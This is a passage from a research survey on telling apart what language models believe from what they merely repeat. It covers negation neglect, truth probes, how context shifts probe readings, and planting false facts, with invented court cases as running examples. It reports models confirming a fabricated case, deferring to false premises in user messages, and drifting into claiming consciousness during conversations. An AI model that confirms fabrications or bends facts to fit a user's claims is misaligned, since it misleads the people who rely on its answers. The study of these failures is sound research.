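A weak trace of a court case from training can be enough for a model to answer "yes" correctly when asked about the case, but not enough for it to name the case unprompted. A lawyer might ask for precedents and get none, then name a real case and have the model confirm it. The model was not necessarily just agreeing with the lawyer the second time.

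Davidson and colleagues then rewrote every paraphrase with a new answer and continued training. The models switched to producing the new answer, but when asked to verify answers, they confirmed both the old and the new. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state. Some of these answers may not conflict, since a disease can have two cures. But the training text never said that the old answer had become wrong, and news about court cases often leaves that out too. After an appeals court reverses a ruling, a model might confirm both that the plaintiff won and that the plaintiff lost.

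Commercial models also showed a weaker form of this. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 whether a given song held a given rank on the Billboard Hot 100 in a given week. The models rejected other top-ten songs more reliably than the song that had held that rank the week before or after. Only one song can hold a rank in any week, so a model that said yes to two songs for the same rank and week was wrong about at least one.

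A model that confirms both the true version of a fact and a rival version has no settled belief about which is true, and asking about both versions reveals this. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 produced the right score half the time, accepted the right score 80 per cent of the time and rejected a wrong one 88 per cent of the time. If the two judgements are independent, it will accept only the right score in about 70 per cent of cases (0.80 × 0.88) and both scores in about 10 per cent (0.80 × 0.12). Someone who asked only about the right score would count that 10 per cent as knowledge.

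### Familiar names

Familiarity has its own signal inside the model. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for it with sparse autoencoders. These re-express a model's activations as a combination of a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers took basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model could recall at least two facts about it. If it got every fact wrong, they counted the name as unknown. They then scored each feature by

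s = f_known − f_unknown

where f_known is the share of known names on which the feature is active and f_unknown the share of unknown ones. A feature that was active on 90 per cent of known names and 5 per cent of unknown ones would score 0.85.

In two Gemma 2 models and a Llama model, some features scored high for all four types of name. One, a known-name feature, was active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another, an unknown-name feature, was active on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature in the smaller Gemma assistant, it declined nearly every question. Strengthening the known-name feature made it invent details about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it would otherwise have declined to answer questions about. The effects were weaker in the other two models.

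The unknown-name feature seems to work by interfering with recall. Attention heads in the later layers normally carry facts about a name to the place where the answer begins, and the feature makes them attend less to the name. The feature already exists in the base model, so assistant training appears to have reused it to decide when to decline to answer.

These features track whether the model can recall something about a name, and Ferrando and colleagues did not test whether they distinguish real names from famous invented ones. A model that has read a lot about the *Varghese* affair can recall plenty about that fake case, so its known-name feature would probably be as active as it is for the real case *Zicherman*. If the model relies on that feature alone, it will call *Varghese* real. The unknown-name feature could also lead a model to deny that an obscure but genuine ruling exists.

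Statements about well-known fiction and statements about newly invented things also affect a model's other judgements differently. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, used true statements, false statements, statements about well-known fiction ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean") and statements about newly invented things ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates"). They asked 16 open models whether true statements were true, false or neither. They then repeated each question after 100 fictional or invented statements, and counted how many true statements each model stopped accepting.

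They made a parallel test on the activations. They trained a truth probe to separate true statements from all others, retrained it with the fictional or the invented statements labelled as true, and counted the true statements that it no longer recognised. The table gives the losses as a percentage of the true statements accepted at first, calculated from the counts in the study:

| Subject | Answers, after fiction | Answers, after inventions | Probe, with fiction | Probe, with inventions |
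|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 43 | 59 | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| Uses of medicines | 60 | 66 | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| Meanings of words | 45 | 53 | 5.9 | 46.8 |

Unfamiliar inventions did more damage than familiar fiction in every row, and their activations were closer to those of factual statements. The models thus seem to represent well-known fiction separately from fact, but to represent a new invention much like a fact that wasn't in their training data. By analogy, a model should distinguish *Varghese* from real cases more easily than it distinguishes *Lindqvist* from them, since nobody has written about *Lindqvist*.

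Some of the loss in the answers may come from adding 100 sentences of any kind, because the first round of questions had nothing placed before them. The difference between fiction and inventions, which ranges from 6 to 17 points, is better evidence for the effect of familiarity than the sizes of the losses.

### When the training text calls the case fake

A model trained on documents that call a claim false may come to assert the claim. Researchers found this effect in experiments published in 2026 and named it negation neglect. A model trained on the news reports about *Varghese* could therefore come to assert that the case is real, even though the reports say it was invented.

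They made up six claims, among them that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level Python textbook. For each claim they generated documents that presented it as true, then added several sentences before and after the text warning that the story was fabricated. They trained a large Qwen model on these documents, one claim at a time, and tested it with 50 questions per claim. The questions included some designed to expose a model that was only parroting the claim. These are the shares of answers that treated the claims as true:

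| Training documents | Per cent |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5 |
| Claim presented as true | 92.4 |
| The same, with warnings before and after | 88.6 |
| Warnings that also give the true version of events | 39.9 |
| Sentences that deny the claim directly (two claims) | 0 and 7 |

The model could understand the warnings. When the researchers put the same documents in its context instead of training on them, it treated the claims as true only 15.3 per cent of the time. In a smaller Qwen model, training raised the rate of treating claims as true from 12 per cent to above 97 per cent, even when the documents described the claim as fiction or gave it a 3 per cent chance of being true.

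The last row of the table shows familiarity without belief. The 7 per cent came from documents stating that Brennan Holloway, an invented man, is not a dentist. In open questions the trained model denied that he was one, but it still filled a gap in a sentence about his job with "dentist", because training had linked that word to his name.

Whether a model believes *Varghese* is real depends a lot on how the training text is worded. "ChatGPT invented *Varghese*" puts the denial in the same sentence as the name, and the Qwen model mostly learned correctly from denials worded this way. A web page that reprints the fake opinion under a warning is more like the documents that misled the model. Reports that explain what happened fall between the two, because they supply the true version of events.

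It is unclear how far the result applies to ordinary pre-training. The researchers trained on a concentrated set of documents about one claim, whereas pre-training mixes a story with billions of other texts, many of which contradict it or treat it as fiction. Models treat Harry Potter as fiction, for example. But in rough early tests by the same researchers, models gave the conclusions of retracted scientific papers when a question touched on the topic, and mentioned the retraction only when asked about the paper itself. The researchers consider this hard to interpret because the training text may also include the papers without the retraction notice. A model could do the same with *Varghese*, calling it fake when asked about it by name but repeating its supposed rule when asked how bankruptcy affects filing deadlines. A researcher should therefore ask both kinds of question.

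The wording of the denial also matters in the test. Kim, Koo and Lim report in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies* that models often miss how a negation changes the meaning of a question. If a model answers "yes" to both "Is *Varghese* real?" and "Is *Varghese* not real?", it may have overlooked the "not". Asking "Did someone make up *Varghese*?" avoids this problem because the question has no "not" to overlook.

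A false premise and a true one can also have different effects. In *It's Not a Lie If You Believe It*, the blogger shubhamg asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 which character in an episode of the sitcom *Seinfeld* takes a lie detector test. The model answered the plain question wrongly once in 180 attempts. When a message full of typos assumed the right answer, the model contradicted it in 19 of 30 attempts and named the character better known for lying. The next version, Opus 5, did so in 2 of 30. This is a single question about a sitcom, but the method suits court cases. A researcher can ask about *Varghese* neutrally, then assume in the question that it is fake, then that it is real. A model that believes the case is invented should treat it as invented all three times.

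### Searching the training text

If the training text is public, one can look up whether the model had a sentence available to repeat. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a search system for the OLMo models, whose complete training data is open. For the largest of the models it covered, that is 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. The system relies on an index that sorts every position in the training text alphabetically by the words that follow, so it can find a phrase much as a reader finds a word in a dictionary. It processes an answer in five steps:

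1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training text. A stretch may not run past the end of a sentence.
2. It keeps the most distinctive ones, up to 5 per cent of the number of tokens in the answer. To measure this, it multiplies together how common each token is in the training text, so long stretches with rare words come first.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each stretch.
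4. It merges stretches that overlap and excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how many important words they share with the question and the answer.

A 200-token answer would produce at most ten stretches of text, and a name like "Varghese" would count for far more than "the court held that". The search took about 4.5 seconds on average.

Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the answer. The phrase may be so common that the model could have learned it from many places or composed it afresh. In their evaluation, GPT-4o rated the relevance of the top document at an average of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3. A match can also come from a text that contradicts the answer, so anyone who uses the search should read the surrounding page. For example, ChatGPT's assurance that *Varghese* "does indeed exist" would probably turn up in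 any large collection of recent web text, because journalists and bloggers quoted it in articles about the error.

Finding no match is also weak evidence, since a few changed words can hide the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested *OLMoTrace* by renaming the variables in code snippets and searching for the originals. *OLMoTrace* did well on snippets of 7 tokens but fell far behind a rival method on those longer than 15, because each new name broke up a matching stretch. The same would happen if a model repeated a paragraph from a real opinion but changed the names of the parties.

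A model may produce a passage word for word without having read it in that form. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a way to test this, in which researchers find passages that a model can continue exactly for 25 tokens, delete every copy of them from the training data, and train again. In an earlier experiment of this kind, reported in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), the retrained model could still complete some of the deleted passages. One was a numbered list of American presidents with their terms of office, which a model can reconstruct from other texts. Legal writing has many formulaic passages, so an exact match between an answer and a court opinion need not mean that the model memorised the opinion.

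### Which training text mattered

Another approach is to estimate how much each training example contributed to an answer. The usual tool, an influence function, approximates what would happen if one removed the example and trained the model again. For a training example z and an answer q, the estimate is

I(z, q) = g_q · H⁻¹g_z

where g_z describes how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error on z, and g_q does the same for q. H describes how the error curves as the weights change, and its inverse corrects for that. A high value means that learning z also helps the model to give answer q. For large models researchers have to approximate H, so the result is an estimate of an estimate.

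Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked such estimates by removing text and retraining. They trained a small model on Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts, each linking two names, such as Warsaw and Poland, that appeared together in at least ten sentences. They then retrained it without the sentences that mentioned both names of a fact it had learned. If one of the names was fairly rare, they also removed the sentences that mentioned only that name. Accuracy fell by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5 per cent.

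The first model got about 660 of the facts right. The second got 261 of those wrong but gained others that the first had missed, so the overall drop was small. It still got about 400 of the original facts right after the removal. The model may have inferred them from related text or guessed a typical answer from the list of options, and the filter may have missed sentences that used unusual names. Among the ten sentences that one method rated most influential for each fact, only 19 per cent mentioned both names and 66 per cent mentioned just one. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) likewise found that influential examples often match a fact only in part, or just make a certain answer more likely in general.

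An answer about a court case could be right even if no single document contained it. A model might link a surname to an airline because each appears often in lawsuits in its training text. That link is neither a repeated sentence nor a belief about the case, and it could produce an invented name such as *Lindqvist v. Gulf Meridian Airways* as easily as a real one. But the models studied were far smaller than commercial ones and had learned few facts.

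### The same origin, a different use

All of a model's parametric knowledge comes from training, and most of what it can state about court cases must come from text. One could therefore object that belief and repetition are not distinct, because a belief about *Zicherman* is just training text that the model repeats more flexibly.

A model's information about a case does come from training text, but people also learn about court cases by reading, and we still say they have beliefs about them. A student who has memorised "*Zicherman* was decided in 1996" as a string of sounds can only repeat it, while one who understands it will also object if a brief from 1994 cites the decision. A model has a belief in the functional sense to the extent that it draws consequences like this from a fact, wherever it learned the fact. This is a matter of degree, because a model may draw some consequences and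 miss others.

Inferences are better evidence of belief than paraphrases because a model could have read many wordings of a fact but is less likely to have read every consequence. If the training text is open, a researcher can choose a consequence and search for several wordings of it, since an exact search misses paraphrases. The 1994 brief would be a reasonable choice for *Zicherman*, but it tests belief in the case's date more than belief in its existence, because a model could reason the same way about a case it considered fictional. To test existence, the researcher could describe a legal problem that the case helps to solve, without naming the case, and see whether the model relies on it.

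A correct inference can still be a lucky guess. Calderon and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning let models answer 5 to 20 per cent of the facts they had apparently not encoded. The same problem therefore needs to be posed about a matched invented case, such as *Lindqvist*, to show how often the model answers correctly without any information.

*FictionalQA* and the experiments by Davidson and colleagues do not fill this gap, because their questions are about facts that the training documents state directly. Researchers who plant a fact in a model themselves can test its consequences with better control, and they call the result belief depth. Even a perfect score would not convince people who regard models as libraries rather than believers. For most commercial models, outsiders also cannot check whether an inference is new, because the developers do not publish the training text.

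## Reading from activations whether the model treats a statement as true

If a model believes that *Zicherman* is real, its activations for that statement should differ consistently from its activations for statements it takes to be false. Researchers look for that difference with truth probes, which work like source probes but separate true statements from false ones.

### Probes trained with labels

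In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a truth probe on 6,084 labelled statements about six topics, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false). As *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes, they ran the statements through two models with about 7 billion weights each and recorded the activations at five of the 32 layers. They trained a small neural network for each layer to turn its activations into a number between 0 (false) and 1 (true). They always trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, so the network could not succeed by learning facts about one topic.

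Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment with a 33-billion-parameter Llama model. Their probes classified 69 to 97 per cent of the statements correctly. The highest scores were for statements about capitals, which overlapped with the statements about cities used in training. For each test, they kept only the best of ten probes.

### Probes trained without labels

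Someone has to know the right answers to label the statements, and people can be wrong. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, avoided labels by using a rule of logic: a statement and its denial cannot both be true. They called the method contrast-consistent search (CCS), and it has four steps:

1. Write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
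2. Record the model's activations for both versions.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the probe could just detect which word came last.
4. Train a probe that gives the "Yes" version a probability p⁺ of being true and the "No" version a probability p⁻, with as small a loss as possible.

The loss for one question is

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

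The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 to everything, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalises a probe unless at least one of the probabilities is close to 0. Training minimises the average of L over all the questions. For the question "Is *Zicherman* a real case?", some possible outputs would give these losses:

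| p⁺ ("Yes") | p⁻ ("No") | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The answer comes from averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. In the first row, the average is (0.80 + 0.70)/2 = 0.75, so the answer is "Yes". The last two rows give opposite answers but have the same loss, so training cannot determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the better result, so no probe could score below 50 per cent.

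Across ten sets of questions and five models, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time on average, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels. Putting wrongly answered questions before the real one lowered the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but CCS's accuracy stayed about the same (82.1 per cent before, 83.8 after). A probe might therefore find the right answer even when earlier text has led the model to give a wrong one.

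Both methods are old and the models are long out of date, but the objections to the methods also apply to newer probes.

### Negated sentences and properties that accompany truth

Azaria and Mitchell's statements contained almost no negations. Levinstein and Herrmann added some, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Probes that classified 81 to 83 per cent of the original scientific facts correctly were right on only 37 to 41 per cent of the negated ones, which is worse than guessing. The probes apparently gave a sentence and its negation similar scores. When Levinstein and Herrmann added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60 per cent.

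CCS failed differently when Levinstein and Herrmann trained it on pairs of plain sentences and their negations. Its loss was very low, but its accuracy was only 50 to 57 per cent. At the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.97 for affirmative sentences and 0.04 for negated ones, although about half of each group were true. It had learned to detect the word "not", despite the subtraction in step 3. These pairs were simpler than most of those in the original study, so the result does not invalidate the earlier scores, but it shows that a low loss is no evidence that a probe has found truth.

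Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that better training data would not fully solve the problem. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is well settled, and such statements tend to share other properties, such as being easy to verify online or widely believed. A probe that detected "true and commonly believed" would score just as well on the test as one that detected truth. A probe trained on court cases might detect "often cited" or "worded like a case summary". It would then do well on landmark decisions and fail on the obscure ones that a lawyer is most likely to ask about.

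Dropping the labels does not help, because other properties obey the same logic. For any statement x and property P,

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x or not P) = 1

so "true and commonly believed" satisfies the consistency condition exactly as well as "true" does. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that the CCS loss does not single out knowledge, and reports experiments in which the method found other features instead.

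The probe's output is not the model's degree of belief either. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to a forecaster who relies on an uncle's stock tips. The uncle is always wrong, so the forecaster predicts the opposite. These predictions are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but they are not what the uncle believes. Similarly, training rewards a probe for matching the labels, whether or not its output matches what the model believes. CCS makes the problem worse because its confidence loss pushes the output towards 0 or 1 even if the model is unsure.

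Later work has made progress on negation. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, asked models whether a proposed answer was correct and trained a linear probe on the activations. The probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, was 0.815. It fell to 0.650 when the question changed to "Is the proposed answer incorrect?"

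To repair it, they gave a model the same input with different instructions and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The differences lay mostly along a few directions, typically eight. If w is the probe's direction and the columns of E are these directions, the repaired probe is

w′ = (I − EEᵀ)w

which removes from w whatever lies along them. This raised the score on the negated question to 0.802, about the same as that of a probe trained on that question (0.805). When the task was to judge whether a response was safe, the repair raised the score from 0.480 to 0.891. The probes also worked at earlier layers, before the wording of the instruction interfered. A model that wrongly answers "yes" to "Is *Varghese* not real?" may therefore have judged the case correctly and failed only in expressing it.

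Jang and colleagues negated the question, whereas Levinstein and Herrmann negated the statement, so the repair may not work for both. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that the direction separating true from false depends on the layer, the type of task and even simple instructions in the prompt.

### True, or true given this text

Even a probe that measured truth perfectly on isolated statements could mislead someone studying a chatbot with a search tool, because the model processes each statement in light of the text before it. A high reading for "*Lindqvist* is a real case" may mean that the model's weights support the statement, or that the statement follows from a web page in the context.

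Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested how much the preceding text matters. They used school science questions with two options, such as whether New York has its shortest day in December or June. They placed relevant premises ("December is during the winter for New York") before the proposed answer and described each premise as correct or incorrect. In other versions, they replaced the premises with unrelated ones or random characters, or left them out.

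These are the average readings of the most accurate linear probes on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The first number in each cell is for answers that the premises support, and the second is for answers that they contradict.

| Text before the answer | Probe trained without premises | Probe trained with premises |
|---|---|---|
| Premises described as correct | 0.78 / 0.24 | 0.92 / 0.10 |
| Premises described as incorrect | 0.59 / 0.41 | 0.60 / 0.40 |
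| No premises (all answers) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The premises moved the readings in the right direction, as evidence should move a belief, even for a probe trained without them. But random characters moved that probe's readings about as far as the real premises did, and unrelated premises moved them 0.9 times as far. Training with premises roughly halved these errors. So if a reading changes after a web page is added, the change could come mostly from the extra text rather than from what the page states.

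Denials caused more trouble, because describing a supporting premise as incorrect raised the reading to about 0.60 when it should have lowered the reading or left it at 0.50. In a second set of questions, about pictures the model could not see, one probe gave statements an average of 0.67 after a description that supported them and 0.71 after a note that the same description was incorrect. A page that calls *Lindqvist* a fake could also raise the reading, just by describing the case.

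Schouten and colleagues found no layer where the activations reflected only the weights. The premises affected the probe at every layer where it did better than chance. They also compared a base model from the OLMo family with the assistant made from it. In the assistant's later layers, the readings depended more on whether the text called a premise correct or incorrect than in the base model's. Assistant training may therefore make a model more likely to represent what it has just read as true, even when that conflicts with its own assessment.

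The directions seem to play a part in how models draw conclusions. When the researchers shifted a premise's activations towards "false", the reading for an answer the premise supported also fell, by up to about 10 percentage points.

The direction that separates true from false in the activations also changes when a document is present. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) had four models with 3 to 12 billion weights process true and false responses to the same statement, with and without a relevant document. They found the direction for each condition by subtracting the "false" activations from the "true" ones, then measured the angle between the two directions. The angle was close to 90 degrees in the early layers and smallest in the middle ones, but it never reached zero. It was larger when the document contradicted the knowledge stored in the model's weights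 than when it agreed. A probe trained on statements without documents is therefore likely to be least reliable when a document contradicts that knowledge, which is when a researcher most needs the probe.

### Readings that flip during a conversation

The earlier messages in a chat can change the reading as much as a document can. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes on simple yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They then ran Google's Gemma 3 (27 billion weights) on existing conversations in which a chatbot came to claim that it was conscious, or a god. At several points they subtracted the probe's score for the wrong answer to a question from its score for the right one.

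For general science questions, the difference stayed positive throughout. For questions about the topic of the conversation, it became negative, so the probe scored the wrong answers as more factual than the right ones. The researchers had tried to prevent this by including prompts in the training data that told the model to answer everything with the opposite of the truth. The difference still became negative, even though another model had written the conversation. A science fiction story clearly presented as such had a much weaker effect.

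Schwartz's exchange with ChatGPT was of this kind, since ChatGPT had treated *Varghese* as real before he asked about it. A truth probe applied at that point might well have given a high reading, and testing the probe on unrelated facts would not have revealed a problem. The remedy is to apply the probe in a new conversation as well. *Not One Belief* (2026) uses a related design, training a probe on the first turn of a conversation and applying it unchanged after the user's next message.

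Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model may be playing a role that the conversation calls for. If so, the probe measures what is true within that role. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) also warns that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

### What a model believes while it answers

A model's wrong answer can also lead it to make further errors, because the answer becomes part of the context for what follows. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied when a model takes back a wrong answer without being asked to. They asked questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City" and collected wrong answers, such as Hillary Clinton. In a separate conversation, they asked the model where Clinton was born. If it named another city, they counted the first answer as an error the model had the information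 to detect. They then showed the model its wrong answer and let it continue writing.

The three main models, with 7 or 8 billion weights, seldom corrected themselves. Llama-3.1-8B took back 26 per cent of its wrong answers to such questions and 15 per cent of its wrong answers to a set of questions about the children of celebrities. The other two took back between 1.5 and 13 per cent.

To find out why, Yang and Jia trained linear truth probes on right and wrong answers to general knowledge and science questions, none of which involved retractions. They applied the probes just after the model's answer. The readings separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, but were much better at predicting whether the model would take an answer back. When the reading was high, the model usually stood by its answer, even if it gave contrary information in the separate conversation. Yang and Jia describe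 the probe as measuring the model's momentary belief rather than its parametric knowledge.

They also changed the activations at the last token of the answer. Shifting them towards "incorrect" made the models retract more than 70 per cent of all answers, and shifting them towards "correct" almost eliminated retractions. The direction therefore influences what the model does, but it does not add knowledge. In one test with Llama, the shift towards "incorrect" raised the share of wrong answers retracted from 57 to 97 per cent, but half of the answers Llama then retracted were right.

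The gap between momentary belief and parametric knowledge may be smaller than it looks. To reject Clinton, a model has to combine the question's requirement of a birth in New York with the fact that Clinton was born elsewhere. It may have that fact stored but fail to apply it, without ever representing Clinton as a native New Yorker. Either way, the timing of the reading matters, because a model that has just written *Lindqvist* into a legal brief may show a high reading for the case then, but reply in a new conversation that it knows of no such decision.

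### Decoding two competing answers

A truth probe gives one number for one statement. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) instead measured which of two answers was more prominent in a model's activations while it reasoned. A typical prompt stated that, according to the BBC, the capital of France is New York, then asked for the capital.

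They took the activations from one layer at one point in the reasoning and inserted them into a second run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then wrote about Paris, those activations counted as containing Paris. They repeated this across many layers and positions. The Belief Dominance of an answer b during a piece of reasoning g is

BD(g, b) = (1 / (|g| · L)) Σᵢ Σₗ ψ(hᵢˡ, b)

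where |g| is the number of positions, L the number of layers, and hᵢˡ the activations at position i and layer l. The score ψ is 1 if the model produced b from those activations and 0 if not. Suppose the researchers tested 200 sets of activations and got Paris from 90 and New York from 130 (some produced both). The dominance would be 0.45 for Paris and 0.65 for New York, and the difference, −0.20, would favour New York.

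They used only questions that the models answered correctly when no false claim was present. These are the median differences for Gemma 3 (27 billion weights) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion), where positive numbers favour the true answer:

| Prompt | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| False answer mentioned in a neutral sentence | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| False answer asserted | −0.35 | 0.21 |
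| False answer credited to an anonymous Reddit post or similar | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| False answer credited to an encyclopedia or similar | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| Instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| Instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

Asserting the false answer had a far larger effect than mentioning it, so the measure reflects more than how often a name appears in the prompt. The false answer also carried more weight when it came from a reliable source than from an unreliable one. In another test, the researchers strengthened the answer that the model had not chosen. This moved the final probabilities towards that answer in 67 to 85 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. They counted any such movement as a success, even if the model's final answer stayed the same.

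Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as a representation that emerges in response to an input and guides the output, which is a looser sense than a stored state. Gemma had the right answers stored, yet one false sentence reversed the sign. Activations that yield "New York" also show that the model is processing New York, possibly to report the user's claim or argue against it. The researchers averaged over the whole reasoning so that brief mentions would count for little, but a long discussion of a claim the model rejects would still count.

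The method suits questions whose possible answers are two distinctive names, such as which of two judges decided a case. It would be harder to apply to the question of whether *Lindqvist* exists, because "real" and "invented" are common words that could appear in the decoded text for many reasons.

### Four criteria for a belief

Each of these methods finds something in the activations that has some features of belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for deciding whether it counts as a belief. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) tests these criteria with linear probes on each layer's overall activations and on individual attention heads.

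| Criterion | What it requires | Example with a court case | Result in Mendozza and Søgaard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly right where the model should have true beliefs | High for landmark decisions, low for well-known fakes | Strong in large models |
| Coherence | Readings respect logic and do not depend on wording | Opposite readings for "*Zicherman* is real" and "Someone made up *Zicherman*" | Moderate |
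| Uniformity | The same method of reading works across subjects | A direction found with cities and companies also works for court decisions | Achieved with varied training data |
| Use | The model relies on the representation to produce its output | Shifting "*Zicherman* is real" towards "false" makes the model stop citing it | Shifting the activations reliably changed behaviour |

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because true beliefs should help to explain why a model performs well. Coherence matters because contradictory readings would not establish what the model believes. Uniformity is a practical requirement, since researchers want to apply a probe to statements whose truth they don't know. The requirement that the model use the information distinguishes a belief from information that is merely readable.

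No single criterion is enough. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes for accuracy and Burns and colleagues trained them for a form of coherence, but both kinds failed on negations. Use is the hardest criterion to test, because nobody knows in detail how a model turns a belief into an output. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest shifting the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and then asking the model what to take out in the rain. If it recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, it was probably relying on that representation.

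All four criteria are matters of degree, and the results of Mendozza and Søgaard support the view that large models contain representations that work much like beliefs, particularly in single attention heads. These representations are only moderately coherent, however. The need for varied training data also means that a direction found with one subject may not work for another, so a researcher interested in court cases should include some in the training set.

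None of the four criteria requires a belief to last. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how much a model's beliefs should stay the same within a conversation, partly because methods for tracking them were still immature. A representation could therefore meet all four criteria during one conversation and be absent in the next. Showing that a belief is stored in the weights also requires varying the context.

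### A court case with and without documents

A researcher could apply a truth probe to the statement "*Lindqvist v. Gulf Meridian Airways* is a real court decision" with no document, after a page that affirms the case, and after a page that denies it. The wording of the statement and the position at which activations are read should stay the same in all three conditions. The probe's training data should include legal statements that follow documents, since the probes of Schouten and colleagues made smaller errors when their training data included premises.

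The readings also need controls. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* found that moving a probe from plain text to a chat format shifted all its readings but preserved the gap between true and false statements. Researchers should therefore compare each real case with a matched invented one rather than rely on a fixed threshold. Testing with a page of random characters and a page on another subject would show how much any added text shifts the reading.

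Suppose the matched invented case reads 0.50 without a document. These made-up readings illustrate the main patterns:

| No document | Page affirms | Page denies | What this would suggest | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.80 | The weights support the case, and one page changes little | Whether the probe detects truth or a familiar name |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.15 | The weights support the case, but the page outweighs them | Whether the model accepts the denial or only represents what the page states |
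| 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.12 | The model has little or no information of its own, and the reading comes from the page | Whether the model accepts the page |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.75 | Any discussion of the case raises the reading | Whether the model has taken in the denial at all |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | The weights count against the case | Whether the model takes it for a fake or does not recognise the name |

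A reading of 0.50 doesn't prove that the model has no belief. A probe with two labels has no output for "neither", so it must score an unknown case somewhere between true and false, possibly far from the middle. Dies and colleagues found that the activations for newly invented things resemble those for factual statements, so a probe might well give *Lindqvist* 0.70 even with no document. Comparing it with the matched case would reveal this, because that case should also read about 0.70.

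When the reading changes with the page's content, the researcher can present the same text in one prompt as a page from a court's website and in another as an extract from a novel. If the reading for *Lindqvist* rises equally in both, the probe is tracking the text whether or not it is presented as fact. If the reading rises only for the court's website, the model is at least distinguishing a claim from a story. That still wouldn't prove that the model accepts the claim, because it could be representing what a reader of the website would conclude.

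For the readings without a document, *Varghese* helps test whether the probe is only detecting familiar names, because the name is well known but the case is fake. If the probe reads high for *Zicherman* and low for *Varghese*, familiarity cannot explain the difference. If it reads high for both, it may be detecting familiar names, or negation neglect may have led the model to believe that *Varghese* is real, in which case the probe would be reading a false belief correctly.

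## Planting facts whose origin is known

A high truth-probe reading for *Zicherman* is hard to interpret because nobody has a record of how the model got its information. Researchers can create such a record by inventing a fact and adding it to a model themselves. For example, they could plant an account of the ruling in an invented case, *Lindqvist*. If the model's description of the ruling then matches their details, it must have come from what they added.

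Researchers can also give the same fact to two copies of a model, putting it in one copy's prompt and training it into the other's weights. The first copy only has to read the fact, while the second has to have stored it. A test that gives the same result for both copies cannot distinguish reading from stored belief, even if its results on real cases look convincing. The planted facts are usually false, so that the original training text does not support them and may contradict them.

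### Four classes of fact and three ways to plant them

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum and colleagues planted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights. They sorted the facts into four classes by plausibility:

| Class | Facts | Example | What the weights hold against it |
|---|---|---|---|
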